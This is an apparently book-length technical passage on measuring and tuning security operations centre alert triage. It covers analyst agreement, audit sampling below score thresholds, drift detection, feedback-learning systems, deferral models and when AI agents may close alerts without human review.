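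Recorded reasons need checking, though. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six past cases from their own SOC and 30 minutes to judge and explain them. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, but only 22 of those 60 came with a correct explanation. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed alerts about some developers' traffic, but only one could say why the alerts were false. Some explanations only copied the SIEM's output. Analysts often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the asset database. Requiring analysts to link to the evidence would make copied or guessed reasons easier to spot.

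Analysts' original labels are worth keeping because any later tidying discards information. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model trained on grades from customers' analysts, who sort incidents into true positives, benign positives and false positives. When grades on an incident conflict, the system uses the majority grade and treats a tie as a true positive. It drops incidents with no grade. These rules are sensible for training, but the resulting data no longer shows which incidents analysts disagreed about. The model's reported precision of 87% and recall of 41% measure agreement with customers' grades, including any wrong ones.

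### Disagreement and haste

The analysts in Moosmann's study were right 83% of the time, but four of the six cases were false alarms, so answering "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. Three of the 12 analysts dismissed a real connection to an attacker's control server. The time limit of about five minutes a case may have contributed, but many SOCs work under similar pressure. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick closures. But their interviewees also said that analysts who monitor other companies' networks raise many doubtful alarms because they fear missing something a customer will blame them for.

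Researchers usually measure agreement between analysts with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance is important when attacks are rare. If two analysts each flag 10 of 1,000 alerts and never flag the same one, they still agree on 980, or 98%, but their kappa is about −0.01.

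Ghifiardi and Rachman had analysts at the telecommunications company judge past alerts again, without seeing the models' scores or the recorded verdicts. On a random set of 2,000 alerts that the models had not ranked highly, three analysts escalated 62%, 17% and 24%, and their agreement was no better than chance (average kappa −0.02). Agreement was higher on two sets of alerts that the models had ranked highly, where pairs of analysts reached kappas of 0.59 and 0.42.

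The researchers conclude that unranked queues are hard to triage consistently, but their study is better evidence that hurried analysts use different shortcuts than that careful analysts disagree. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, which leaves just over a second for each of 2,000 alerts, so nobody can have investigated them one by one. One analyst judged 3,027 alerts and matched the recorded verdict on every one, perhaps by sorting them on a field that predicts the verdict.

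Agreement was much higher in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated attacks and harmless cases for testing AI investigators. Its security engineers agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions, with a kappa of 0.87. But one engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it, and a reviewer who can see the first answer is likely to agree with it more often. The rate for working analysts is probably between the rates in these two studies, and a SOC would need to measure its own to know it.

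A SOC can estimate how often its analysts are wrong by giving a random 5% of the queue to two analysts who don't see each other's answers. In the running example, this is 15 alerts a day and takes 150 minutes of extra work. A third person settles the disagreements, and the SOC keeps all the answers. If the two analysts disagree on 10% of alerts and make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. If the answers are timestamped, the SOC can also check whether accuracy falls during a shift, which Ndichu and colleagues propose as a measure of alert fatigue.

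Double review can't reveal mistakes that both analysts make. If both believe that tunnelling alerts always come from student projects, they will agree on every one, including any that an attacker caused.

### Labels that repeat the tool's verdict

Analysts who see a tool's verdict before deciding are more likely to agree with it, as happened in Microsoft's phishing trial. Their dispositions then make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a tool calls 1,000 alerts harmless and 20 of them are attacks, a true error rate of 2%. At the rates from that trial, analysts would record about 17 of the attacks if they judged the alerts unaided, but only 11 if they saw the verdict first. The measured error rate would be 1.7% in the first case and 1.1% in the second. A model trained on the second set of dispositions would have nine attacks labelled as harmless in its training data.

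This can happen with much simpler outputs than an AI verdict. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the category that the SIEM had assigned to each alert predicted the recorded verdict almost perfectly. Given a recorded threat and a recorded harmless alert picked at random, the category ranked the threat higher 99.5% of the time. The categories may be excellent, analysts may have read and followed them, or, as the researchers also suggest, engineers may have revised the category rules in light of earlier verdicts. The records alone can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers recommend an audit before anyone puts the models into service.

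An assistant's written drafts can also shape the record. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, the two researchers relied on the assistant's output to close their own tickets before they offered it to other analysts. Anyone who later used those tickets to measure the assistant would partly be comparing its output with itself.

The SOC can get independent labels by hiding the tool's verdict on a random share of alerts until the analyst has recorded an answer. The random tenth of the queue on which analysts record a first judgement can be used for this. The SOC acts on the analyst's final decision but uses the first judgement to measure the tool. It should also hide the score, the explanation and any colour coding, and shuffle these alerts so that their position in the queue doesn't hint at the verdict.

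In the running example, hiding the verdict on a tenth of the queue would cover 900 alerts in 30 days. The difference in the share of alerts that analysts mark as attacks with and without the verdict would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If they mark 31% as attacks when the verdict is hidden but only 27% when it is shown, seeing the verdict has probably changed some of their answers.

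Experts can also label a separate set of cases. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe a Microsoft ranking tool designed not to depend directly on operational signals that are "sparse or biased". They also published expert priority labels for 9,980 incidents from 499 organisations. Analysts opened alert details more often when the tool ordered the queue than when it was sorted by severity. These clicks show that the ranking directed analysts' attention, but not whether the incidents warranted it.

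### Auditing alerts below the threshold

Dispositions don't include attacks that scored below the threshold, so a team that counted only recorded attacks would conclude that its threshold catches every attack.

An audit sample fills this gap. A program draws alerts at random from below the threshold, and analysts investigate them fully. Analysts shouldn't choose the alerts themselves, because they would pick the interesting ones. They also shouldn't know which alerts belong to the audit, since someone who knows that an alert scored 0.003 will expect to find nothing. The SOC can mix the sample into the ordinary queue with the scores hidden.

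In the running example, the team collects 30 days of alerts at a threshold of 0.05. It samples the band just below the threshold more heavily because attacks are more common there.

| Score | Alerts in 30 days | Checked | Attacks found | Alerts each check stands for | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and above | 9,000 | 9,000 | 2,760 | 1 | 2,760 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 9 | 180 |
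| Below 0.01 | 282,000 | 500 | 0 | 564 | 0, but possibly up to 1,692 |

The fifth column is the sampling weight, the number of alerts in the band divided by the number checked. In the middle band, each attack found represents nine, so the team missed about 180. Pooling the two samples without weights would greatly overstate this number, because 20 attacks in 1,500 checks is 1.3%, which would imply 3,880 missed among the 291,000 alerts below the threshold.

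The lowest band may still contain attacks even if analysts find none in a random sample. If a share p of its alerts is malicious, the chance of finding no attacks in 500 random checks is (1 − p)^500. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.6%, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound on the malicious share. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same bound. Across 282,000 alerts, a 0.6% share would be 1,692 attacks.

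Recall therefore depends heavily on the lowest band:

- with no attacks in the lowest band: 2,760 ÷ (2,760 + 180) = 94%
- with 1,692 attacks there: 2,760 ÷ (2,760 + 180 + 1,692) = 60%

The true figure in this example is 92%, because the lowest band holds about 60 attacks, but the team cannot know this. The estimate for the middle band is also uncertain. With 20 attacks in 1,000 checks, the number missed there could be from about 110 to 275, though this changes recall by only a few points.

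One measure in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is negative predictive value, the share of dismissed alerts that are benign. It would barely differ here, at 99.9% if the team missed 180 attacks and 99.4% if it missed 1,872.

The calculation also depends on the auditors being right. If they wrongly marked 1 in 100 harmless alerts as attacks, about ten of the 20 finds would be mistakes, so a second analyst should confirm every find. If they recognise only 90% of the attacks they check, the 180 becomes 200 and the upper bound for the lowest band becomes 1,880. Likewise, the 2,760 is correct only if analysts recognised every attack in the queue, which double review can test.

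At ten minutes each, 1,500 checks over a month take 250 hours, as much time as 50 of the team's 300 daily investigations. If the checks replaced the 50 lowest-scoring alerts in the queue each day, the team might miss about three more attacks a day, or 90 over the month, while the audit finds 20. The audit is still worth doing for the information it provides, but it needs its own staff time.

### Narrowing the range

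Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lowest band, so further checks should go there. Moving 500 checks from the middle band to the lowest would add no work and would probably raise the lower limit on recall from 60% to 73%. The figures in the table are calculated with the middle-band estimate kept at 180.

| Checks below 0.01 | Attacks found | Upper bound on attacks in the band | Recall is at least |
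|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 1,692 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 846 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 282 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 1 | about 270 | 86% |

Three thousand checks would take the whole team ten days, but the team could instead do 500 a month for six months. It can combine the monthly results only if the model, the detection rules and the attacks have stayed much the same.

A small sample can also overstate the problem. There is about a 10% chance that 500 checks would include one of the 60 attacks in the lowest band. That one attack would be counted as 564, and estimated recall would drop from 94% to 79%. The team should enlarge the sample before reacting to a single find.

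With simulated attacks, the team doesn't have to search for rare events, because it knows the right answer in advance. If it runs 60 different attacks and 54 raise an alert that scores at least 0.05, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 96%. A recall of 60% would look very unlikely if the simulations resembled real attacks, but they may not, because a team tends to simulate techniques it already knows. Penetration tests can provide some of these cases without extra simulations, as long as the SOC tags their alerts as simulated and leaves them out of the base rate. The SOC should count techniques instead of alerts, because one technique can raise many alerts. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, 92% of the alerts from outside penetration tests related to a single software flaw, Log4j.

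Incidents discovered in other ways, such as through user reports or threat hunting, provide a check that doesn't depend on the score. For each one, the team looks up whether the attack raised an alert and, if so, what score that alert received. Yang and colleagues traced 11 successful attacks this way. Four had raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from account owners and other outside sources. An audit sample could not have found these four because it draws only on existing alerts. But traced incidents are too few to estimate recall precisely, with only 11 in about four years.

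Tracing incidents back also requires old records. For two of the 11 attacks, the incident reports mentioned alerts that the researchers could no longer find in the logs. Investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, so a SOC that deletes low-scoring alerts after 30 days will often have lost the scores before it needs them.

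## Adjusting thresholds and models from feedback

In the running example, the IT department starts installing a new program on every laptop. The installer opens a command-line window and contacts an unfamiliar server, so each installation raises an alert that scores between 0.05 and 0.2. The number of alerts in that range rises from 120 a day to 240, but only 12 are attacks, the same as before. At a threshold of 0.05, the queue grows from 300 alerts a day to 420, but the team can investigate only 300.

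The table compares four responses, again at $20 for each investigation and $2,000 for each missed attack.

| Response | Investigations a day | Attacks caught | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate everything above 0.05 (needs more staff) | 420 | 92 | $24,400 |
| Work from the highest score down until time runs out | 300 | About 86 | $34,000 |
| Raise the threshold to 0.2 | 180 | 80 | $43,600 |
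| Exempt the rollout's 120 alerts | 300 | 92 | $22,000 |

Raising the threshold to 0.2 is the worst of the four options. It cuts recall from 92% to 80% and leaves the team with unused time for 120 investigations. Working down from the highest score at least uses that time. The figure of 86 assumes that the attacks are spread evenly through the band.

The exception works best because it removes only the alerts that the rollout caused, but an attacker who learns of it can disguise malware as the installer. The exception should therefore specify the detection rule, the installer's digital signature, the company's deployment server and the laptops due for installation that day. A file name alone is not enough, since anyone can rename a file. The exception should also expire automatically when the rollout ends.

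Analysts should keep checking a random sample of the exempted alerts. Checking a tenth of them means 12 alerts a day, or two hours' work. If the exception covered many attacks, the sample would soon show it, but there is only a one in ten chance of catching a single attack that imitates the exempted activity. Keeping such an attack from being exempted depends on the exception's narrow conditions.

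### Which feedback calls for which change

An exception is the narrowest change a SOC can make. The others affect progressively more alerts, or more of the decision.

| Change | What it affects | Feedback that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited exception | One known source of alerts | Many closures as authorised activity, all with the same cause |
| Recalibrated scores | The probability attached to each raw score | The share of attacks no longer matches the scores, but still rises with them |
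| Moved threshold | Every alert near the line | Scores match outcomes, but staffing or the cost of a miss has changed |
| Retrained model | The ranking of all alerts | Attacks turn up among low scores, or many kinds of harmless alert score high |
| Changed deferral policy | Whether the model or a person decides | Analysts keep correcting the model's decisions on one kind of alert, or hardly ever do |

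Recalibration would be a mistake in the rollout. The band now contains 120 installer alerts with no attacks and 120 other alerts with 12 attacks. The share of attacks in the band has therefore fallen from 10% to 5%, and the scores would look too high in a reliability table. A correction based only on the raw score would lower the scores of both groups and push some real attacks below the threshold.

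If a long phishing campaign ends and the share of attacks halves in every band, recalibration is the right change. After recalibration, an alert that used to score 0.08 scores about 0.04 and drops out of the queue, although nobody has moved the threshold. If this leaves the team with spare time, it can lower the threshold to review more alerts. The team should make these changes one at a time so it can tell which one caused any new misses.

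Retraining on the rollout's alerts would teach the model to treat this behaviour as harmless even after the rollout ends. Retraining is for problems that changing the threshold can't fix. For example, if a new kind of attack scores 0.02, as do thousands of harmless alerts, any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would give the team too many alerts to review.

### How many labels justify a change

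The number of alerts analysts need to check depends on what the SOC wants to conclude. If they investigate 60 of the installer alerts and find no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of attacks among such alerts is about 5%, which puts them below the current threshold. Lowering the bound to 1%, the level at which investigation stops being worthwhile under the cost rule, takes 300 checks with no attacks found. Confirmation from the IT department that the alerts come from its own installer is better evidence than either set of checks, because labels for 300 near-identical alerts largely repeat one judgement.

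The team can detect a large change in the band's share of attacks fairly quickly. It has time to label about 120 of the band's alerts a day, or 240 in two days. If 10% of the band's alerts were still attacks, those 240 would contain 24 attacks on average, and the chance of finding 12 or fewer would be less than 1%.

Changes in recall are much harder to confirm because they have to be measured on attacks. With about 50 attacks from separate intrusions, a team has an 80% chance of noticing that recall has dropped from 92% to 80%. It would need about 1,500 to have the same chance of noticing a drop to 90%. Few SOCs will ever have that many, so small differences in recall between two models are a poor reason to switch.

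### Detecting drift

Analysts would notice the rollout on the first morning, but slower changes can go unnoticed for months. Ndichu and colleagues name three common drift detectors, which monitor a stream of numbers from the model and can trigger retraining.

The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each new value exceeds the usual average, after subtracting a small tolerance, and sounds an alarm when the running total exceeds a set level. Suppose the band usually has 120 alerts a day, the tolerance is 10 and the alarm level is 150. The rollout adds 110 to the total each day, so the alarm sounds on the second day. If the volume rose to only 140 a day, the total would grow by 10 a day and the alarm would sound on the sixteenth.

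Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent values and compares its older and newer parts. When their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The drift detection method (DDM) tracks the model's error rate and signals drift when the rate rises well above its lowest level so far.

Error rates require labels, which arrive late and come almost entirely from alerts above the threshold. If attackers switched to a technique that scores 0.02, DDM would detect no new errors. Counts and average scores need no labels, but they can't show whether a change is harmful, and ordinary events such as weekends also affect them. The SOC should compare Mondays with Mondays and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than to retrain automatically. Checking which features have shifted also helps. In the rollout, nearly all the extra alerts share one rule and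 one server, which suggests adding an exception.

### Models that learn from analysts' labels

An active-learning loop chooses the events that analysts label and trains on their answers. Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues (2016), in *AI 2*, tested such a loop on three months of logs from a large online platform. Each day, their system:

1. calculates 24 measures of each user's behaviour, such as the number of places the user signed in from
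2. scores how unusual each user is with three outlier detectors, and combines the scores
3. shows the most unusual cases to an analyst, who labels each one as normal or as a type of attack
4. trains a second model on all the labels so far
5. uses both the outlier score and the new model to choose the next day's cases.

Keeping the outlier detectors may help the system find attacks unlike any that analysts have labelled. In the twelfth week, with 200 cases a day, the system detected 86.8% of attacks, while outlier detection alone found 7.9%. The average improvement over the twelve weeks was smaller, at 3.41 times.

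The false-positive rate was 4.4%. Two hundred cases a day can include at most 200 false positives, so if the rate has its usual meaning, the test covered no more than about 4,500 harmless users a day. The platform had hundreds of thousands. The same rate across all of them would produce many thousands of false alarms, so the test was probably much easier than the platform's real traffic. Recall also counts only known attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that unreported attacks appear in their data as legitimate activity.

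*Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that adjusts the anomaly detector itself after each answer from an analyst. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of many small parts. When the analyst marks the highest-scoring case as harmless, the method lowers the weights of the parts that made it score high, and when the analyst confirms an attack, it raises them.

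In a simplified version, a nightly backup gets 0.9 for using a rare server, 0.8 for the hour and 0.7 for the large transfer. With all weights at 1, its total score is 2.4. Suppose each "harmless" answer from the analyst lowers each weight by a fifth of that feature's value. After five such answers, the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the backup scores 0.46. The analyst no longer sees it, as intended. But someone stealing data at night through a rare server would also score 0.46, because the score depends only on these three features.

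DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, reduces labelling by having analysts label clusters of events rather than single events. A neural network learns which earlier events help to predict each event on a machine. The system clusters events that have similar histories, and later events that fit a cluster get its label. According to Ndichu and colleagues, this cut analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in less than 0.001% of cases. If the underestimation figure is a share of all events and only 0.01% of them are attacks, it could amount to one attack in ten. A wrong label also spreads to every later event that fits the cluster. The system needs a history of events before it can start, and an attacker might insert events to make an attack resemble a harmless cluster.

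### Learning from triage decisions

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, use the decisions that analysts already make instead of the extra labelling that systems like DeepCASE require. Two of the three work for Sophos, a vendor that monitors other companies' networks and runs the system in its SOC.

AACT first sorts each alert into one of about 4,000 categories. It then calculates how analysts have handled other alerts in that category, or alerts that involve the same user, machine or address, both recently and over a longer period. It does this for the customer concerned and across all customers. A model trained on past alerts uses these histories, along with a few fixed facts about the alert, to predict whether an analyst would open an investigation. The system closes alerts that score low enough and ranks the rest. Each new analyst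 decision updates the histories at once, so the scores adapt without retraining the model.

In the rollout, a system like this would lower the score of installer alerts after analysts had closed the first few dozen, without anyone having to write an exception. But nobody would have set an expiry date or limited the conditions for the lower score, and alerts about any malware in the same category would also score lower.

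Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. In Turcotte and colleagues' development data, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million deserved investigation, a 1.36% false-negative rate would mean about 5,700 missed alerts. The number of missed incidents would be lower, because an average investigation contained five alerts.

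The bigger uncertainty is what counts as a miss. The model predicts what analysts would do, and Sophos labels an alert as benign whenever an analyst leaves it out of an investigation. If analysts consistently make the same mistake, the labels therefore treat it as correct, and the model can learn to repeat it. Auditing a sample of closed alerts could reveal such mistakes.

### Learning when to defer

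A model defers when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A fixed deferral rule might send analysts every alert on which several classifiers disagree. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed rule with one that changes with experience. A first model gives each alert one of five priorities, from "critical" to "normal". A second model, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), either accepts that priority or defers to an analyst.

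The system keeps a store of alerts that analysts have validated, sorted by priority. If a new alert matches one in the store, it takes the stored priority and skips the second model. For any other alert, the second model receives a list of numbers called the state:

- the first model's priority, from 4 for critical to 0 for normal
- for each feature of the alert, the priority of the stored alerts with the same value, or 10 if there is no match or the matches disagree
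- the priority of the group of stored alerts that is closest overall
- the analyst's answer once there is one, and 10 until then.

The action is 1 to defer and 0 to accept. Accepting scores zero. Deferring loses 5 points if the first model was right and gains R points if it was wrong, where R is larger for serious alerts. If the chance of an error is p, deferring gains points on average when p × R exceeds (1 − p) × 5, or equivalently when p exceeds 5 ÷ (R + 5). This ignores any effect on later rewards.

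| Correct priority | Points for a correction | Deferring pays if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 36% |
| High | 7 | 42% |
| Medium | 5 | 50% |
| Low | 3 | 63% |
| Normal | 1 | 83% |

These limits are far too high for the SOC in the running example, which wants an alert investigated if it has even a 1% chance of being an attack. With the same penalty of 5, a correction would have to earn 495 points to bring the limit down to 1%. Jalalvand and colleagues say that a SOC can change these point values. It should derive them from its own costs, since they have the same effect as a threshold but are much harder to interpret.

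The second model gets a reward of 0 for accepting a priority, whether or not the priority was correct, so it learns only from the alerts it defers. It compensates by sometimes acting at random, 75% of the time at first and about 7% after twelve weeks. Some of these random choices send an analyst an alert whose priority the model would have accepted, much like an audit sample.

The test ran on two public datasets of network attacks and simulated twelve weeks at about 400 alerts an hour. Instead of real analysts, it used the datasets' true labels to simulate one analyst who had 48 minutes an hour for reviews and never made a mistake.

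On UNSW-NB15, the system correctly prioritized 97.7% of the critical alerts it processed, compared with 86.4% for a fixed deferral rule and 84.1% for the first model alone. Deferrals fell from 16 an hour in the early weeks to 10 in the last weeks. This 37% reduction is a change over time within one system, although the paper's introduction presents it as a gain over the alternatives. The fixed rule deferred fewer alerts than the system on this dataset.

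On CICIDS2017, the system was 100% accurate on the 348 critical alerts it processed before the simulated analyst's time ran out. The other 205 kept the first model's priority, which was right 62.4% of the time, so accuracy over all 553 critical alerts was about 86%, compared with about 60% for the fixed rule.

A real analyst would also put mistakes into the store. At 13 deferrals an hour, the average on CICIDS2017, a 5% error rate would add about 16 wrong entries a day. Each would override the first model on every matching alert, and the system has no way to correct these entries. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a second reviewer or regular audits of the store.

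### How feedback can blind a system

Suppressing a rule's alerts because analysts keep closing them can make a mistake permanent. Suppose 5% of the alerts from one rule are attacks. There is a 21% chance that the first 30 investigations find none (0.95^30). If the SOC then suppresses the rule's alerts, it collects no more labels for them and never learns that it was wrong. If the SOC instead overestimates a rule's risk, the alerts stay in the queue, and analysts correct the estimate as they keep closing them.

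Errors of the first kind accumulate over the years. This is suppression drift, and each step towards it looks reasonable at the time. Random checks of suppressed alerts prevent it and take little work. Checking ten of the alerts suppressed by that one rule each month would give a 95% chance of finding at least one attack within six months.

An attacker can also cause the misleading feedback on purpose. Someone with a stolen password could sign in from the same address every day for a month and do nothing else. Analysts would find no damage and close the alerts, and a system that scores alerts by past closures would rate that address safer each time. The attacker could then use the account to copy files.

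Flooding the queue works even against a SOC with no learning system. An attacker who generated 120 harmless-looking alerts a day with scores between 0.05 and 0.2 would put the team in the same position as the rollout did. If the team then raised the threshold to 0.2, analysts would no longer see any real attacks in that band.

The SOC can make this harder by counting repeated alerts from one source as a single label, and by refusing to lower a score because of closures that nobody has confirmed outside the tool. For the stolen password, confirming the closure would mean asking the employee. The SOC can also cap how far scores or thresholds move without approval, and rerun a set of simulated attacks after every change to see whether any has dropped below the threshold.

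Researchers have given little attention to such limits. In a survey, Ndichu and colleagues found that the field lacks a formal, auditable way to tune detectors from the outcomes analysts record while guarding against suppression drift and blind spots that an attacker controls. Only seven of the survey's 87 core studies involved people and systems adapting to each other, and tests against an attacker who adapts were rare. A SOC that adopts a learning system today therefore has to build most of the safeguards itself.

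### Trial runs and rollback

A new model should first run beside the old one, scoring the same alerts without affecting how they are handled. Only the alerts on which the two models disagree can show which is better. Suppose each model flags 300 alerts a day, and 250 of these are the same. Analysts already investigate the 50 that only the old model flags. The SOC also adds to their queue a random ten of the 50 that only the new model flags, without marking them, which adds 100 minutes of work a day. Without these checks, the alerts that only the new model flags would have no dispositions and could never count in its favour.

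After 20 days, analysts have checked 1,000 alerts that only the old model flagged and found 80 attacks (8%). They have also checked 200 alerts that only the new model flagged and found 28 attacks (14%). Switching would therefore catch about three more attacks a day, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 5.5. This justifies the switch if the new model is no easier to fool. After five days with the same percentages, the interval would still have included a drop in the number of attacks caught.

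The trial should also include a very simple rule. *CT0* (2026) tested a learned model on 1.59 million alerts from simulated attack scenarios, combined into 47,064 groups. When analysts could review a quarter of the groups, ranking by the model kept 6.0% of those linked to attacks, while ranking by the number of alerts alone kept 42.4%. Picking groups at random would have kept about 25%, so the model did much worse than chance. The model used only the alerts' signatures and rough counts, and one with more context might do better. But a SOC that had tested it only against a similar model could easily have missed the failure.

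Before the switch, the team should write down the conditions for switching back, such as two simulated attacks dropping below the threshold or a queue above 350 for three days in a row. It should also keep the old model, score repair, threshold and exceptions ready to restore within minutes.

Alerts the SOC missed in the meantime stay unread after the settings are restored. If the team had raised the threshold to 0.2 for the first five days of the rollout, 1,200 alerts would have gone unread, about 60 of them attacks. Reading them all would take 200 hours. Removing the installer alerts first would halve the work, and the team could start with the highest-scoring alerts among the rest.

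Systems that learn continuously are harder to roll back, because the labels they have learned from remain when the settings change. Reinstalling last month's version of AACT would not help if the histories it uses still contained a month of bad closures, and a restored deferral model would still apply wrong entries in its store. The SOC therefore needs dated copies of the histories and the store, and a way to remove the labels from one analyst or source and recalculate the rest.

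## Deciding which alerts may be closed without a person

A SOC leaves most alerts unread because they score below the threshold. If AI agents investigate the rest, the SOC also has to decide which of those a person should see. When an agent judges an alert harmless, it can close the alert itself or leave the verdict for an analyst to review. Microsoft's phishing agent closes the reported emails it judges harmless, so analysts don't spend time on them.

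Bono defends this practice with his trial results. Analysts who saw a "harmless" verdict usually agreed with it, so he concludes that having them review such emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

### What a review costs and catches

The trial's figures only partly support him. Analysts who saw the verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless, and they spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. The time needed to catch one attack is therefore

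1.8 minutes ÷ (share of "harmless" verdicts that are wrong × 0.54)

If 1 verdict in 20 is wrong, as in the trial, catching each attack takes about 67 minutes, which most SOCs would gladly spend. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, it takes about 56 hours.

Reviewers who saw the verdict also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless emails, compared with 35% for the control group, which saw no verdicts. The table gives the average cost per "harmless" verdict. It uses the running example's costs of $2 per analyst minute and $2,000 per missed attack, and adds $20 for following up each false alarm.

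| What happens to "harmless" verdicts | 1 in 20 wrong | 1 in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them all | $100 | $2 |
| Analysts review them all with the verdict shown | $52 | $7 |
| Analysts review them all with the verdict hidden | $28 | $12 |
| Analysts review a random tenth with the verdict hidden | $93 | $3 |

Having analysts review alerts with the agent's verdict shown is the cheapest option only if between about 1 in 170 and 1 in 110 of its verdicts are wrong. If fewer are wrong, the SOC should let the agent close the alerts, and if more are wrong, analysts do better without seeing its verdict. These limits are rough because the miss rates used to calculate them come from one planted attack per analyst.

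Bono writes that the trial's 80% precision and recall closely match Microsoft's internal measurements. At that accuracy, about 1 in 37 "harmless" verdicts would be wrong in a queue like the one he drew his emails from. Automatic closure would then be the cheapest option only if a missed attack cost less than about $430. A missed attack could cost that little when an employee has reported the phishing email, since that employee was already suspicious, but colleagues may have received the same email and believed it.

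He also concludes that automatic closure does not reduce protection. With the agent at 80% accuracy, the group with automatic closure caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, he estimates the difference at four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But a trial of this size can't rule out a real loss. If analysts had also reviewed the "harmless" verdicts, they would have caught about 81% of attacks.

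### Judging a sample with the verdict hidden

A SOC can let the agent close most alerts and send a random sample to analysts without showing them its verdict. The closest evidence for how well this works comes from the control group, which caught 83% of the planted attacks and took 2.4 minutes per harmless email.

Suppose an agent gives 200 "harmless" verdicts a day. Reviewing them all with the verdict shown takes six hours, while judging a sample of 20 with the verdict hidden takes 48 minutes. Analysts will catch only about 8% of the agent's misses this way, so the sample is mainly useful for measuring the error rate. If 1 verdict in 20 is wrong, a month's 600 checks will include about 30 attacks, and analysts should find about 25 (83%). If they find none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ (600 × 0.83), or about 1 in 170. That is just low enough for automatic closure at the costs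 above.

A second person has to confirm each email that an analyst flags. At the control group's rate, analysts would flag about 200 harmless emails in the month, so without this check, an agent that made no mistakes would appear to be wrong a third of the time.

### Why language-model agents dismiss real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) reports what agents searched for before they closed an alert. The researchers replayed four days of logs from a simulated attack through a working SIEM and drew 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. Each agent received one alert and had to decide what else to look up. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the miss rates may not apply to newer models.

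The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's work. The best was also the simplest, an agent that made up to three searches and then answered, but it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70.2%. The researchers identified three patterns behind the errors:

- **Treating an empty search as evidence of harmlessness.** One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.
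- **Reviewing its own verdict.** One agent that reread its work corrected 16 wrong verdicts and spoiled 79 right ones. Another, which wrote itself checking questions, corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
- **Searching no harder before closing an alert.** The agents made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, and four of the five found fewer records before a dismissal.

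At least one of the five agents caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so the evidence was usually there to find.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several language-model roles. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second challenges that verdict using the evidence but not the first role's reasoning. A third decides or has more evidence gathered, and it requires a stronger case to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its F1 was 0.958, compared with 0.371 to 0.744 for the five earlier agents. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless, so about 1 closure in 145 was wrong.

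The system seems to miss fewer attacks because of how the first role gathers and records evidence. In a test on 300 alerts, that role alone caught as many attacks as the full system (92.6%). The challenge and the final decision, handled by the other two roles, seem mainly to remove false alarms. The third role overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms.

The benchmark was also easier than a real queue. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. The agents weren't told which alerts were attacks, but a real SOC would also get plenty of harmless alerts from the same rules. On a second simulated attack, AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts, but there were only 20.

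Given the same instructions, five open-weight models had F1 scores ranging from 0.098 to 0.952 on the 300 alerts, and the best was one of the two smallest. A SOC therefore can't assume that an agent will stay reliable when its vendor changes the model. The researchers present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

### Levels of autonomy and the evidence for each

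A SOC can make different decisions for different alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests actions | Make every decision |
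| 2 | Prepares responses and carries out routine ones | Approve critical actions |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks, such as removing phishing emails | Supervise, and handle unusual cases |
| 4 | Runs most operations from detection to recovery | Audit decisions and set policy |

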